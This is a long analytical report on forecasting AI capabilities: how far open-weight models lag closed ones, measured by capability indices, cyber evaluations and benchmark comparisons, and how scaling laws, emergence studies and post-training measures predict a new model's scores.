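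Suppose, in an invented example, that closed models have reached five capability levels. Open-weight models matched three of them after 3, 4 and 5 months, and the other two remain unmatched after 6 and 8 months. The finished lags average 4 months. Including the unfinished lags at their current lengths raises the average to 5.2 months, which is still too low because both are still growing. Statisticians call such data right-censored and usually handle it with the Kaplan–Meier estimator. At each finished lag, the estimator multiplies the share of levels still unmatched by the fraction of remaining levels that were not matched at that point. The share falls to 4/5 at three months, 3/5 at four and 2/5 at five, so the median lag is five months. A level that a closed model reached last week has almost no effect on this estimate, which is appropriate because nobody has had time to match it.

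Epoch AI's earlier estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, put the average lag at 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It measured the time between closed and open models reaching the same capability level, so it left out levels that no open model had matched. For the 2026 estimate, Epoch instead calculated, for each day, how long ago closed models had first reached the level of the best available open model. This method takes unmatched closed releases into account, because the lag grows by a day for each day they remain unmatched.

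The rise from about three months to four is weak evidence that open models fell further behind, because the two estimates used different methods and the interval around the earlier estimate already included four months. The change from 7 points to 8 is also hard to interpret, because Epoch re-estimates the whole scale as results come in. For example, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 was about 10 points below GPT-5 in the older edition of the index and about 8 points below it in the newer one, although neither model had changed.

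### How a capability index works

A single benchmark measures lag poorly because some tests become too easy within a year, and developers and testers rarely run every model on the same tests. A capability index avoids this problem by estimating one score per model from whatever test results are available for it.

CAISI explains its version in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. The method, item response theory, comes from the design of exams for people. Each model $i$ has a capability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$. The probability that the model solves the task is

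$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

When capability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. CAISI's staff know only the scores, so they look for the values of $\theta$ and $\delta$ that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. A model gets a high $\theta$ if it solves tasks that most others fail, and a task gets a high $\delta$ if only strong models solve it. Two models that share no tests can still be compared if other models' results link their tests. Only the differences between these values matter, since adding the same number to every $\theta$ and $\delta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

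The formula becomes simpler in terms of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=e^{\theta_i-\delta_j}$$

Raising $\theta_i$ by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, therefore multiplies the odds by ten on every task. CAISI plots capability on a scale where that rise equals 400 points, as in chess Elo ratings, so a difference of $d$ points multiplies the odds by $10^{d/400}$.

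A 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success by ten, but it multiplies the probability by less than ten. A model that solves a task half the time has odds of 1 to 1. With 400 more points, its odds are 10 to 1 and it succeeds 91% of the time. The same gain raises a 10% success rate to 53% and a 90% rate to 98.9%. The scale is useful for forecasting because it has no ceiling, so a straight trend line doesn't run into 100%.

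The drawback is that a single number for every kind of ability can hide large differences between them. The newsletter Interconnects objects that this sort of index combines too many weaknesses and error bars into one figure. In CAISI's own results, GLM-5.2 scored within five percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all five mathematics and science benchmarks. But on PortBench, in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% to GPT-5.5's 78.0%. CAISI fits a separate index for cyber tasks, and a forecaster interested in one kind of work should look for a separate index too.

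### Comparing the estimates

Two other estimates use different data. Mozilla fitted curves to METR's measurements of how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it in half of its attempts. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the result. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, starts from the day each open model's weights came out and finds the first closed model that had scored as high. He uses only the first version of Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which avoids the changes of scale that made K3 appear to get worse in the previous section. Head Topics' Japanese summary, *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, gives his results up to 3 December 2026.

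| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4, or 6 with the stricter rule |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | All its benchmarks together | 6 (like GPT-5.2) |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | 4 (like Opus 4.6) |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 (like Opus 4.6) |
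| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | just under 7 (like Opus 4.5) |
| Mozilla, to September 2026 | Task length in METR's tests | 4.4 |
| Raschka, five models from 2024 to 2026 | Fixed Artificial Analysis index | 2 to 6 |

The estimates agree more closely than their different methods would suggest, though they aren't independent, since several use the same public benchmarks. All are consistent with a lag of four to six months at least some of the time.

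Part of the remaining spread comes from when people measure. Raschka, CAISI and AISI compare an open model with older closed ones as of its release, when its lag is shortest. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open model but was 93 days behind. If open leaders arrive every $k$ months with the same lag $\ell$ at release, the average lag on a random day is $\ell+k/2$. Epoch's daily average includes the wait between open leaders, so it should be longer than a lag measured at release.

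The lag also varies with the length of the tasks. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, from tasks for technical non-experts to tasks for specialists. On the simulated company network, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32, then stalled. AISI treats the longer lag there as weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and can't tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing over a long task. The difference was larger for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the closed frontier.

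AISI estimates a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025 and a shorter lag of 4 to 7 months in 2026, though the 2026 range is based on only two open models. The shortening is consistent with Mozilla's figures, in which the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5. But there is good reason not to extend both of Mozilla's curves, since open models would then implausibly overtake closed ones in roughly a year. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

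A longer series of benchmarks doesn't show the lag shrinking. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a blog post by the AI company Doubleword, compared open and closed models on 18 of Artificial Analysis' measures. The average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months, because a drop in the coding lag from 15 months to one or two offset longer lags on most of the other measures. On the date forecast in the title, the best open-weight model in Raschka's series was still K3.1 Pro, with 337 points against 368 for the closed Claude Fable 5.2.

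#### The lag depends on the budget

This report defines capability for a fixed amount of money a user can spend, but none of these estimates holds spending fixed. On AISI's network test, an attempt with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a user could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Repeated attempts help if a model sometimes succeeds, so the lag could be shorter at equal spending than at equal tokens. They help much less if the model always stalls at the same step.

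For someone who has to run the weights on their own machine, the lag behind closed models is much longer than four months. Mozilla's report, as Tom's Hardware describes it, puts the best open model that fits on one server 10 index points below the top score, and the best that fits on one graphics chip 23 points below.

### Z.ai's claim for GLM-5.2

Developers' own comparisons can make the lag look shorter than it is. Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, so if Z.ai was right, the lag in coding was two months at most.

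CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software benchmark that CAISI wrote itself. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, which implies a lag of more than four months. GLM-5.2 also scored well below Opus 4.8 on PortBench, at 41.7% (standard error 4.5 points) compared with 60.7%.

An independent evaluation on a public test nearly matched Z.ai's result. According to Tom's Hardware, the evaluation company vals.ai ran every model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and found GLM-5.2 within a point of Opus 4.7 and about four points behind Opus 4.8. Only the unpublished tasks gave a different result. CAISI's scores fit this pattern, with GPT-5.5 beating GLM-5.2 by 6 percentage points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench.

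The most likely explanation is training aimed at public benchmarks or similar tasks. But rewriting whole programs is a different task from fixing reported bugs, and GLM-5.2 might just be worse at it. More generally, Epoch AI finds that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and warns that its four-month estimate of the lag may therefore be too short. A forecaster predicting performance on real work should start from a lag measured on unpublished tasks, if one exists, and otherwise add a month or two to the lag measured on public benchmarks.

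Even an impartial ranking of overall ability can be a poor guide to one kind of work. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model. It scored 84.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while Claude Opus 4, a closed model from May, scored 66.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, Kimi scored 56.2% and Opus 4 scored 66.7%. Kimi came out five and a half months after Opus 4, so its lag behind that model was at most five and a half months in mathematics and longer in software.

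### Testing the method on the April 2026 jump

The lag in AISI's cyber study, from the summer of 2026, gives a forecast that can be checked against later events. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. If open-weight models follow four to seven months behind, as in AISI's study, they will reach the same level between August and November 2026.

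AISI warns that its result doesn't predict a repeat of these jumps, and the warning applies to this sum. GLM-5.2 had matched closed models from November and February, so every lag in the study came from before the jump. Competitors might catch up within months if the jump came from a better training method they could find themselves, but the wait could be much longer if it came from a model too large for open developers to train. The earlier lags can't show which explanation is right.

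Open models had not caught up when the window opened. On ExploitBench, which tests building working exploits, CAISI had measured 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3, whose weights came out on 27 July, scored 32.2% in the joint British and American assessment, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The test setups weren't identical, since GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% in that assessment and 21.4% in CAISI's earlier one, but a three-point difference is too small to close the gap between K3 and GPT-5.5. On Raschka's general index, K3 was only 95 days behind, a lag that dates back to GPT-5.5's release. So K3 had caught up with GPT-5.5 in general ability but was still behind in building exploits.

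Evidence from later in the window is more favourable to open models but less rigorous. On 29 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* announced a study in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the fixes. In July, neither GLM-5.2 nor K3 had managed a full exploit on any of the 41 Chrome vulnerabilities. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, because a published fix shows where the flaw is, but GLM 5.3 was evidently capable of serious attacks on a real browser. A smaller test by the security company Hacktron, reported in Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini's *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, ran eight models in one harness to find flaws in a web application. The open models finished narrowly behind the best closed ones.

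The only direct evidence that an open model matched the April level is the 74.7% that Moonshot reported for K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench. K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, a little over six months after GPT-5.5. Moonshot's setup may have been more generous than CAISI's, but it would have to add 34 points to explain all of K3.1 Pro's lead over GPT-5.5. It would have to add only 17.5 to explain the lead over Mythos Preview. It seems likely that an open-weight model reached GPT-5.5's level inside the window, but it is uncertain whether one reached Mythos Preview's. The forecast did fairly well, but a single success doesn't show that the lag will hold for the next jump.

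### What makes the lag longer or shorter

#### Compute

Open developers usually have much less computing power than closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about $5.8\times10^{24}$ operations to train and GPT-5 about $6.6\times10^{25}$, or 11 times as many, although it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5, a difference within the margin of error.

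Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given score, so a developer with less compute can catch up by waiting. If the required compute falls by a factor of $e$ each year and the open developer has $1/k$ of the closed developer's compute, the wait is $\ln k/\ln e$ years. Even if the required compute fell tenfold each year, a developer with one-eleventh of the compute would have to wait slightly more than a year. Moonshot caught up in half that time. Either the estimates of compute are wrong or open developers have other help, such as distillation, published research, or training aimed at the tests.

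By this reasoning, the lag should grow if closed developers increase their compute faster than open ones. An open developer can shorten it for a while with one very large model, as Moonshot did with K3. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thinks the model's size explains many of its gains and that Moonshot won't be able to make such a step again for some time.

#### Distillation and the dispute over K3

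Distillation shortens the lag because a developer can train on a closed model's answers as soon as the model is public, without working out how it was trained. It works less well for abilities that don't appear in the closed model's answers. The Decoder suggests that this explains K3's weakness in cyber tests. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a training set of Claude's answers would contain few examples of that work. The testers had switched those filters off, so they measured abilities in the American models that Moonshot could hardly have copied.

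The explanation is plausible, but the evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude at all is disputed. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the company of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The NSA, CISA and the FBI made a similar allegation in a joint advisory on 8 September. Mozilla's report calls the claim "asserted, and unshown", according to Tom's Hardware. thezvi thinks distillation is clearly only part of the story. GLM-5.2 fits poorly with any general theory that open models copy everything except cyber skills, because CAISI found it two months closer to the frontier in cyber than overall.

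For forecasting, how much distillation contributed matters more than whether Moonshot broke any rules. If distillation does much to shorten the lag, closed developers could lengthen it by restricting access or hiding more of their models' output. The effect would be greatest for abilities they keep behind filters or in unreleased models.

#### Training for benchmarks

Training for particular benchmarks shortens the measured lag more than the real one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, describes in *Import AI 465* a brittleness in K3 that suggests Moonshot tuned it for tests at some cost to its general ability. A much higher rank on familiar public tests than on newer or private ones is a sign of such tuning. K3 came third on SWE-bench Verified but only tenth on the Vals Index, which covers more practical work by AI agents, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

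#### Release timing

Every lag is measured from one company's release date to another's, and companies choose those dates for many reasons. A closed developer that holds back its best model makes open models look closer than they are, which Epoch AI gives as a second reason why its estimate may be too short. Open developers can delay too. @IT reports a finding by the analyst firm RedMonk that the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally grown, increasingly for commercial reasons. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model but took 96 days with Llama 3.1. Moonshot took 11 days with both K3 and K3.1 Pro.

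Some developers stop publishing weights, as Meta did with its Muse Spark model. The lag depends on a few companies, and if the leading one stopped, it might take another developer months longer to match a closed result with an open model. A forecast based on the lag should therefore include an explicit probability that nobody releases the expected model.

### Whether K3 was a surprise

K3's launch on 16 July caused alarm. Axios reported that China had erased America's lead in AI, and shares in Google and Nvidia fell. Moonshot's own benchmark results encouraged this view. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the company's 35 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

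thezvi argues that K3 was roughly what people should have expected. An early, unofficial estimate of its score on Epoch's index lay exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, and he put its true lag at four months or more, most likely six. Part of the shock came from the way open models arrive. Between releases they fall a day further behind every day, and then a new model makes up several months at once. Someone who compares the new model with the previous open one sees a leap, even if progress over the year has been steady.

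The lag method would have prepared a forecaster reasonably well for K3. Subtracting Epoch's four months from 27 July gives late March, when GPT-5.4 Pro was among the best closed models. K3's lag was about a month shorter than that on Raschka's index, and longer in cyber. K3's position on the trend line is uncertain, because the estimate was preliminary and relied largely on public benchmarks, where K3 probably looks stronger than it is in practical use.

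## Predicting a new model's scores from smaller and earlier models

A forecaster who relies on the lag uses no information about the next model. The developer has more information, because it knows how much computing power it will use and has usually trained many smaller models first. Researchers fit formulas called scaling laws to the results of small training runs, then use them to predict the results of a large one. Outsiders can do the same with less data, such as the published scores of a family's smaller models and an estimate of the compute used to train each.

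### From compute to loss to accuracy

During pretraining, a model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over the text, so lower is better. The first step is to fit a power law to the loss:

$$\mathrm{loss}(F)=E+\frac{a}{F^{\alpha}}$$

Here $F$ is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOPs), and $a$ and $\alpha$ come from the fit. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nothing can predict text perfectly. The second step is to fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, from loss to accuracy on a task:

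$$\mathrm{accuracy}=g+\frac{1-g}{1+e^{k(\mathrm{loss}-\lambda)}}$$

In this formula, $g$ is the score from guessing, $\lambda$ is the loss at which a model's score is halfway between $g$ and a perfect score, and $k$ is the steepness.

Meta used a version of this method to forecast the performance of its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained small models using between $6\times10^{18}$ and $10^{22}$ operations each. It measured their loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions rather than on general text. It then fitted a linear relation between compute and that loss, and a sigmoid from the loss to accuracy. On ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the forecast was only slightly below the final model's score. The final run took $3.8\times10^{25}$ operations, 3,800 times as many as the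 largest small run.

The second step extrapolated less far, because Meta also used its older Llama 2 models to fit the sigmoid. The largest of those took about $8\times10^{23}$ operations to train (at six per parameter per token), so the final run was only about 45 times bigger. The paper shows this forecast only for ARC Challenge.

Long extrapolations can be much less accurate. Suppose a developer measures a loss of 2.7 in its smallest runs and 2.4 with ten times the compute. Curves with $E=1.7$ and $E=1.0$ both pass through these two points. At 100 times the compute of the smallest runs, they still nearly agree, giving losses of 2.19 and 2.15. But at 10,000 times, they give 1.94 and 1.78. If $g=0.25$, $k=10$ and $\lambda=1.85$, those losses correspond to accuracies of 47% and 75%. The gap in accuracy is large because the sigmoid is steep at these losses.

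Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) saw the same problem in real runs in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models of up to 268 million. When they repeated the fit on different samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of $E$ varied widely. They also found that tuning matters more than any other part of the method. They couldn't estimate a law reliably with 16 combinations of training settings (such as the learning rate) at each size. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models need this search more than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

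Outsiders rarely have data like this. An open-weight family might come in four or five sizes, and nobody outside the company knows how well it tuned each one. The training data may also differ between sizes. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, but this holds only if the pretraining data stays the same. A developer that improves its data between generations can get a better model at the same loss.

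### Why a smooth loss can hide a jump

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and an answer counts only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability $q$, and mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability $q^{20}$. The loss per step is $-\ln q$.

| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 12% |
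| 0.97 | 0.030 | 54% |

The loss falls by 0.118 from the first row to the second and by only 0.075 from the second to the third, yet the smaller fall brings nearly four times the gain in correct answers. A tester who had only the first model might not notice any ability at all. On a test of 50 such questions, it would score zero more often than not. (Real models can sometimes notice a mistake and go back, so their errors aren't independent and the rise may be less steep.)

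*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" when models below some scale do no better than chance, larger ones suddenly do better, and the smaller models' scores can't be used to predict where the change will come. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jump comes from the researcher's choice of metric. All-or-nothing scoring produces a jump even though the probability that a model gives to the correct answer rises smoothly. The table shows how this can happen, with the same three models' scores rising steadily in the second column and abruptly in the third.

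The metric can't fully explain abrupt improvement. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, scored models by probability on two standard benchmarks, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, and still found that improvement began abruptly. They also point out that in many practical settings people care about the all-or-nothing score. For example, a program that is 90% correct is of little use to someone who wants working software.

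Schaeffer and his co-authors were right that a sudden jump in scores doesn't necessarily reflect a sudden change in the model, and forecasters should use probabilities or partial credit whenever they can get them. But this doesn't fully resolve the prediction problem that Wei and colleagues raised. If all of a forecaster's models fall on the flat part of a curve, the curve won't help predict a new model's score, even if it looks smooth in hindsight.

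### Fitting many public models at once

A steep but smooth curve can also look like a jump if researchers test too few models, such as five spread over several orders of magnitude of compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, filled the gaps with models that other people had already trained. This is difficult with ordinary scaling laws because one developer may get much more out of the same compute than another.

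They collected scores on standard benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families, then looked for weighted combinations of the scores that would account for most of the differences between models. One combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and three for about 97%. Ruan and his co-authors interpret the three as general ability, reasoning and programming. (A capability index keeps only one such number.) Their method then uses two equations:

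$$z_m\approx u_f\log F_m+v_f,\qquad \ln\frac{y_m}{1-y_m}\approx w\cdot z_m+c$$

Here $z_m$ is the list of three skill scores for model $m$, $F_m$ is its training compute and $y_m$ is its accuracy on another, harder task. The numbers $u_f$ and $v_f$ are specific to the model's family $f$, while $w$ and $c$ are the same for all families. The method assumes that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into skill. The second equation is enough for a model that already has benchmark scores, so the method also works for closed models whose developers keep the training compute secret.

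Ruan and colleagues tested the equations by fitting them to 47 weaker models, none trained with more compute than Llama 2 7B, and predicting the results of 30 stronger ones. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. The predictions were much more accurate than those from compute alone and often located the rise in scores using only models that scored slightly above chance. For the two arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the cutoff to a quarter of the compute because too many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores. In another test, they left out the top 10% of models, including GPT-4, on two benchmarks for AI agents and predicted their scores well from models that scored more than ten points lower. Programming skill had a large weight in that fit.

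These were all retrospective tests, in which researchers can unconsciously choose a method that fits the results they already know. To guard against this, the authors published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions for the emergent tasks held up. This check is stronger evidence than the Llama 3 paper's own forecast because it covers more tasks and models and the formulas were public beforehand.

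The method is most useful for a finished model with a few results missing. If a developer has published scores on cheap question-and-answer tests, an outsider can estimate the score on an expensive agent test without collecting much data, since 12 well-chosen models gave about the same accuracy as all 47. For a successor with no scores at all, the forecaster also needs the first equation, including values of $u_f$ and $v_f$ that may change if the developer changes its data or training methods. The forecast then extrapolates from the family's past efficiency, as it would from any other trend line.

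### How often the second step holds

The successes so far come from a small number of benchmarks. On many others, accuracy doesn't follow loss in any usable way.

Multiple-choice scoring is one reason benchmark scores are hard to predict, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model assigns 0.30 to the right option and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 to the three wrong ones, so it answers correctly. A larger model might assign 0.40 to the right option but 0.45 to one of the wrong ones. Its loss on the correct answer is lower, at 0.92 instead of 1.20, but it gets the question wrong. Averaging over many questions removes some of this noise, but it doesn't help if larger models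 systematically assign more probability to a plausible wrong answer.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of scaling and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, some scores fell as the loss improved, some rose and then fell, some were very noisy or had no trend, and some stayed flat before rising steeply.

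Choices that seem minor also changed the result. Researchers who compare models trained on different data have to measure the loss on some common text. On CoQA, a question-answering test, models trained on one dataset looked better than models trained on another when the common text was web pages, but worse when it was computer code. Lourie and colleagues (2025) also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies and showed three where the trend looked different. Scores on CommonsenseQA improved steadily in one study but not in the other, which used fewer answer choices. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in one study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss.

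Apple researchers reached a more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss altogether and fitted accuracy $Q$ directly to compute, after correcting it for guessing:

$$-\ln Q=\frac{A}{F^{\alpha}}$$

If a model's accuracy goes from 30% to 40% with ten times the compute, this formula predicts 50% after a second tenfold increase and 59% after a third. The team trained 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the smaller runs, and used it to predict scores on twelve benchmarks for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on the school mathematics test GSM8K. The team argues that two-step methods do worse because the errors of both steps add up.

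The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Apple used one recipe, chose popular benchmarks, left out results within five points of chance and extrapolated by less than one order of magnitude. Those conditions are close to ideal, and a developer can create them for its own models. Lourie, Hu and Cho used whatever tasks the earlier study had included. Their 39% is a share of the tasks in one study, not the probability that a forecast for a new benchmark will work. It is still a good reason to plot the earlier models' scores on a benchmark before trusting a curve fitted to them.

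### Looking for a jump before it happens

None of these methods helps much if every available model still scores at chance. Snell and colleagues tried to get around this by fine-tuning models on the task, because they had noticed that scores then began to improve in weaker models than with prompting alone. More fine-tuning examples moved the starting point to still weaker models.

Their models were small by current standards. They fitted their formula to checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OpenLLaMA 3B, which has 3 billion parameters, and checked it on the versions with 7 and 13 billion. They described the start of improvement as a bend in a line:

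$$\mathrm{score}=B+A\max(e(n)-\mathrm{loss},\,0),\qquad e(n)=r(\ln n)^{s}+t$$

The score stays flat at $B$ until the loss falls below $e(n)$, then rises with slope $A$. The bend $e(n)$ depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $n$, and $r$, $s$ and $t$ come from the fit. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on different amounts of data and tracked how the bend moved. They then extended the curve back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, which let them predict the loss at which a model will start to succeed without fine-tuning.

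On all four benchmarks tested, the prediction fell within 0.1 of the true loss. The researchers then held back the stronger checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. It succeeded with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model needed on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, one prediction failed between two that succeeded, probably because of noise.

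That is better than having no forecast, but it gives little advance warning. Meta used about 45 times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B as for Llama 2 70B. Even if the method worked, a forecaster using Llama 2 could have predicted only the abilities that appeared early in that gap. The researchers tried a forecast of this kind for APPS, a programming benchmark on which all three Llama 2 models solved almost no problems. Their formula predicted that models would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with an interval from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this because Meta never trained a larger model on the same data.

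A developer can also look for early signs of an ability while a single model is training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for induction, the ability to recognise that a sequence has appeared before and copy what followed it. The models were two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language, whereas Kimi K3 has 93 attention layers. Earlier research had shown that part of the network must first learn to look back at the previous token. Howe measured when that part formed and used it to predict when induction would appear.

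In 30 training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the median warning came 975 steps before induction appeared, or about 15% of the training. The runs developed induction in almost the same order as their warnings came (rank correlation 0.977). Watching the loss gave the same correlation but only 50 steps of notice. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on 20 new runs with a different model width or artificial language. Induction appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of them.

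Howe also built a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons. The simple rule then gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction couldn't develop, but adding a second signal removed the false alarms. This is careful work by a single author on very small models, although the warning sign also appeared before induction in public checkpoints from the Pythia and OLMo families. The bigger obstacle is that the method requires a known internal precursor, and nobody has identified one for finding software vulnerabilities or for any other complex skill a forecaster would worry about. The method also requires access to a model during training, which outsiders don't have.

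### When reasoning models arrived

A change in training methods can break the relation between loss and accuracy for every new model at once. DeepSeek's R1, for example, doubled V3's mathematics score with only about 5% more computing time. The two-step method would have predicted almost no improvement, because so little extra compute barely changes the loss. The forecast would have failed even if the power law for pretraining were perfectly accurate, because the method's second step described models that answer without first reasoning at length.

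*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study by LASR Labs and several partners, measured how this break affected a different forecasting method. The study tested whether a benchmark is still useful once models solve nearly everything in it. The researchers had a language model compare pairs of transcripts in which two models had both solved a question, and judge which showed more ability. They calibrated these judgements on models from the preceding half-year, then predicted how well newer models would do on harder questions that the judge hadn't seen.

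This worked well on 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026, with a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that each new model was as good as the average older one. The researchers also calibrated the judges on models from late 2024 and predicted the mathematical ability of models from early 2025. The error was 0.24 for three models without long reasoning but 6.20 for five reasoning models, which the judges placed 2.1 to 3.0 units too low.

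The units come from item response theory, as in CAISI's index. In the theory's simplest model, an error of 2.1 to 3.0 units means the true odds of success were about 8 to 20 times the predicted odds. A forecaster who expected a 10% success rate on a problem would have seen roughly 48% to 69%.

The long reasoning text may have confused the judges because it looked unlike anything in the older transcripts. Hiding it reduced the error to 3.37, but with so few models the improvement could be due to chance, and the error is still very large. The method also failed to beat the simple average for mathematics in early 2024 and early 2026, when there was no comparable break, so reasoning models can't be the only cause of its failures. It did much better on coding and cybersecurity, but the researchers could test those only from late 2025 onwards, after the break.

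A forecaster can't calibrate on a kind of model that doesn't exist yet. Testing the forecast on the strongest past models, held out from the data, doesn't reveal the problem either if they came from the same era as the rest. At most, past data can justify widening the interval, mainly upwards, when there are signs that developers have found a new way to train models. OpenAI's o1 was such a sign in late 2024.

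### Predicting scores after post-training

Most scaling laws predict only the base model's performance, but people mostly use models after post-training. Several recent papers try to predict post-trained performance directly.

The simplest way to predict how well a base model will do after reinforcement learning is to give it many attempts at each problem and measure its pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so the model must already produce some. A base model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 ($1-0.95^{32}$). *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different points in pretraining and found that those with a higher pass@k beforehand generally scored higher afterwards. Training can also raise a model above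 its original pass@32. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model raised both single-attempt and 32-attempt success, while fine-tuning it on examples first mostly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

Coding agents are harder to predict because a base model can seldom complete a whole software repair. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) therefore tests parts of the job, such as how well a base model predicts the decisive actions in recorded attempts. To check whether these tests measure the base model and not just its developer's skill, the researchers fine-tuned three base models identically on 16.8 billion tokens.

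| Base model | Partial-task pass@32, before fine-tuning | SWE-bench Verified, same fine-tuning | SWE-bench Verified, public score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 13.1 | 28.5 | 38.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 34.6 | 53.1 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 46.9 | 61.2 | 69.2 |

The models rank in the same order in every column. With three models, that would happen by chance one time in six for any one test, so the agreement is encouraging but weak evidence. The last two columns are more useful to a forecaster because they show that the public scores are 7 to 10 points higher than the scores after the shared recipe. That difference includes the developers' own post-training and any differences in harness. The ranking of base models may therefore be easier to forecast than the scores.

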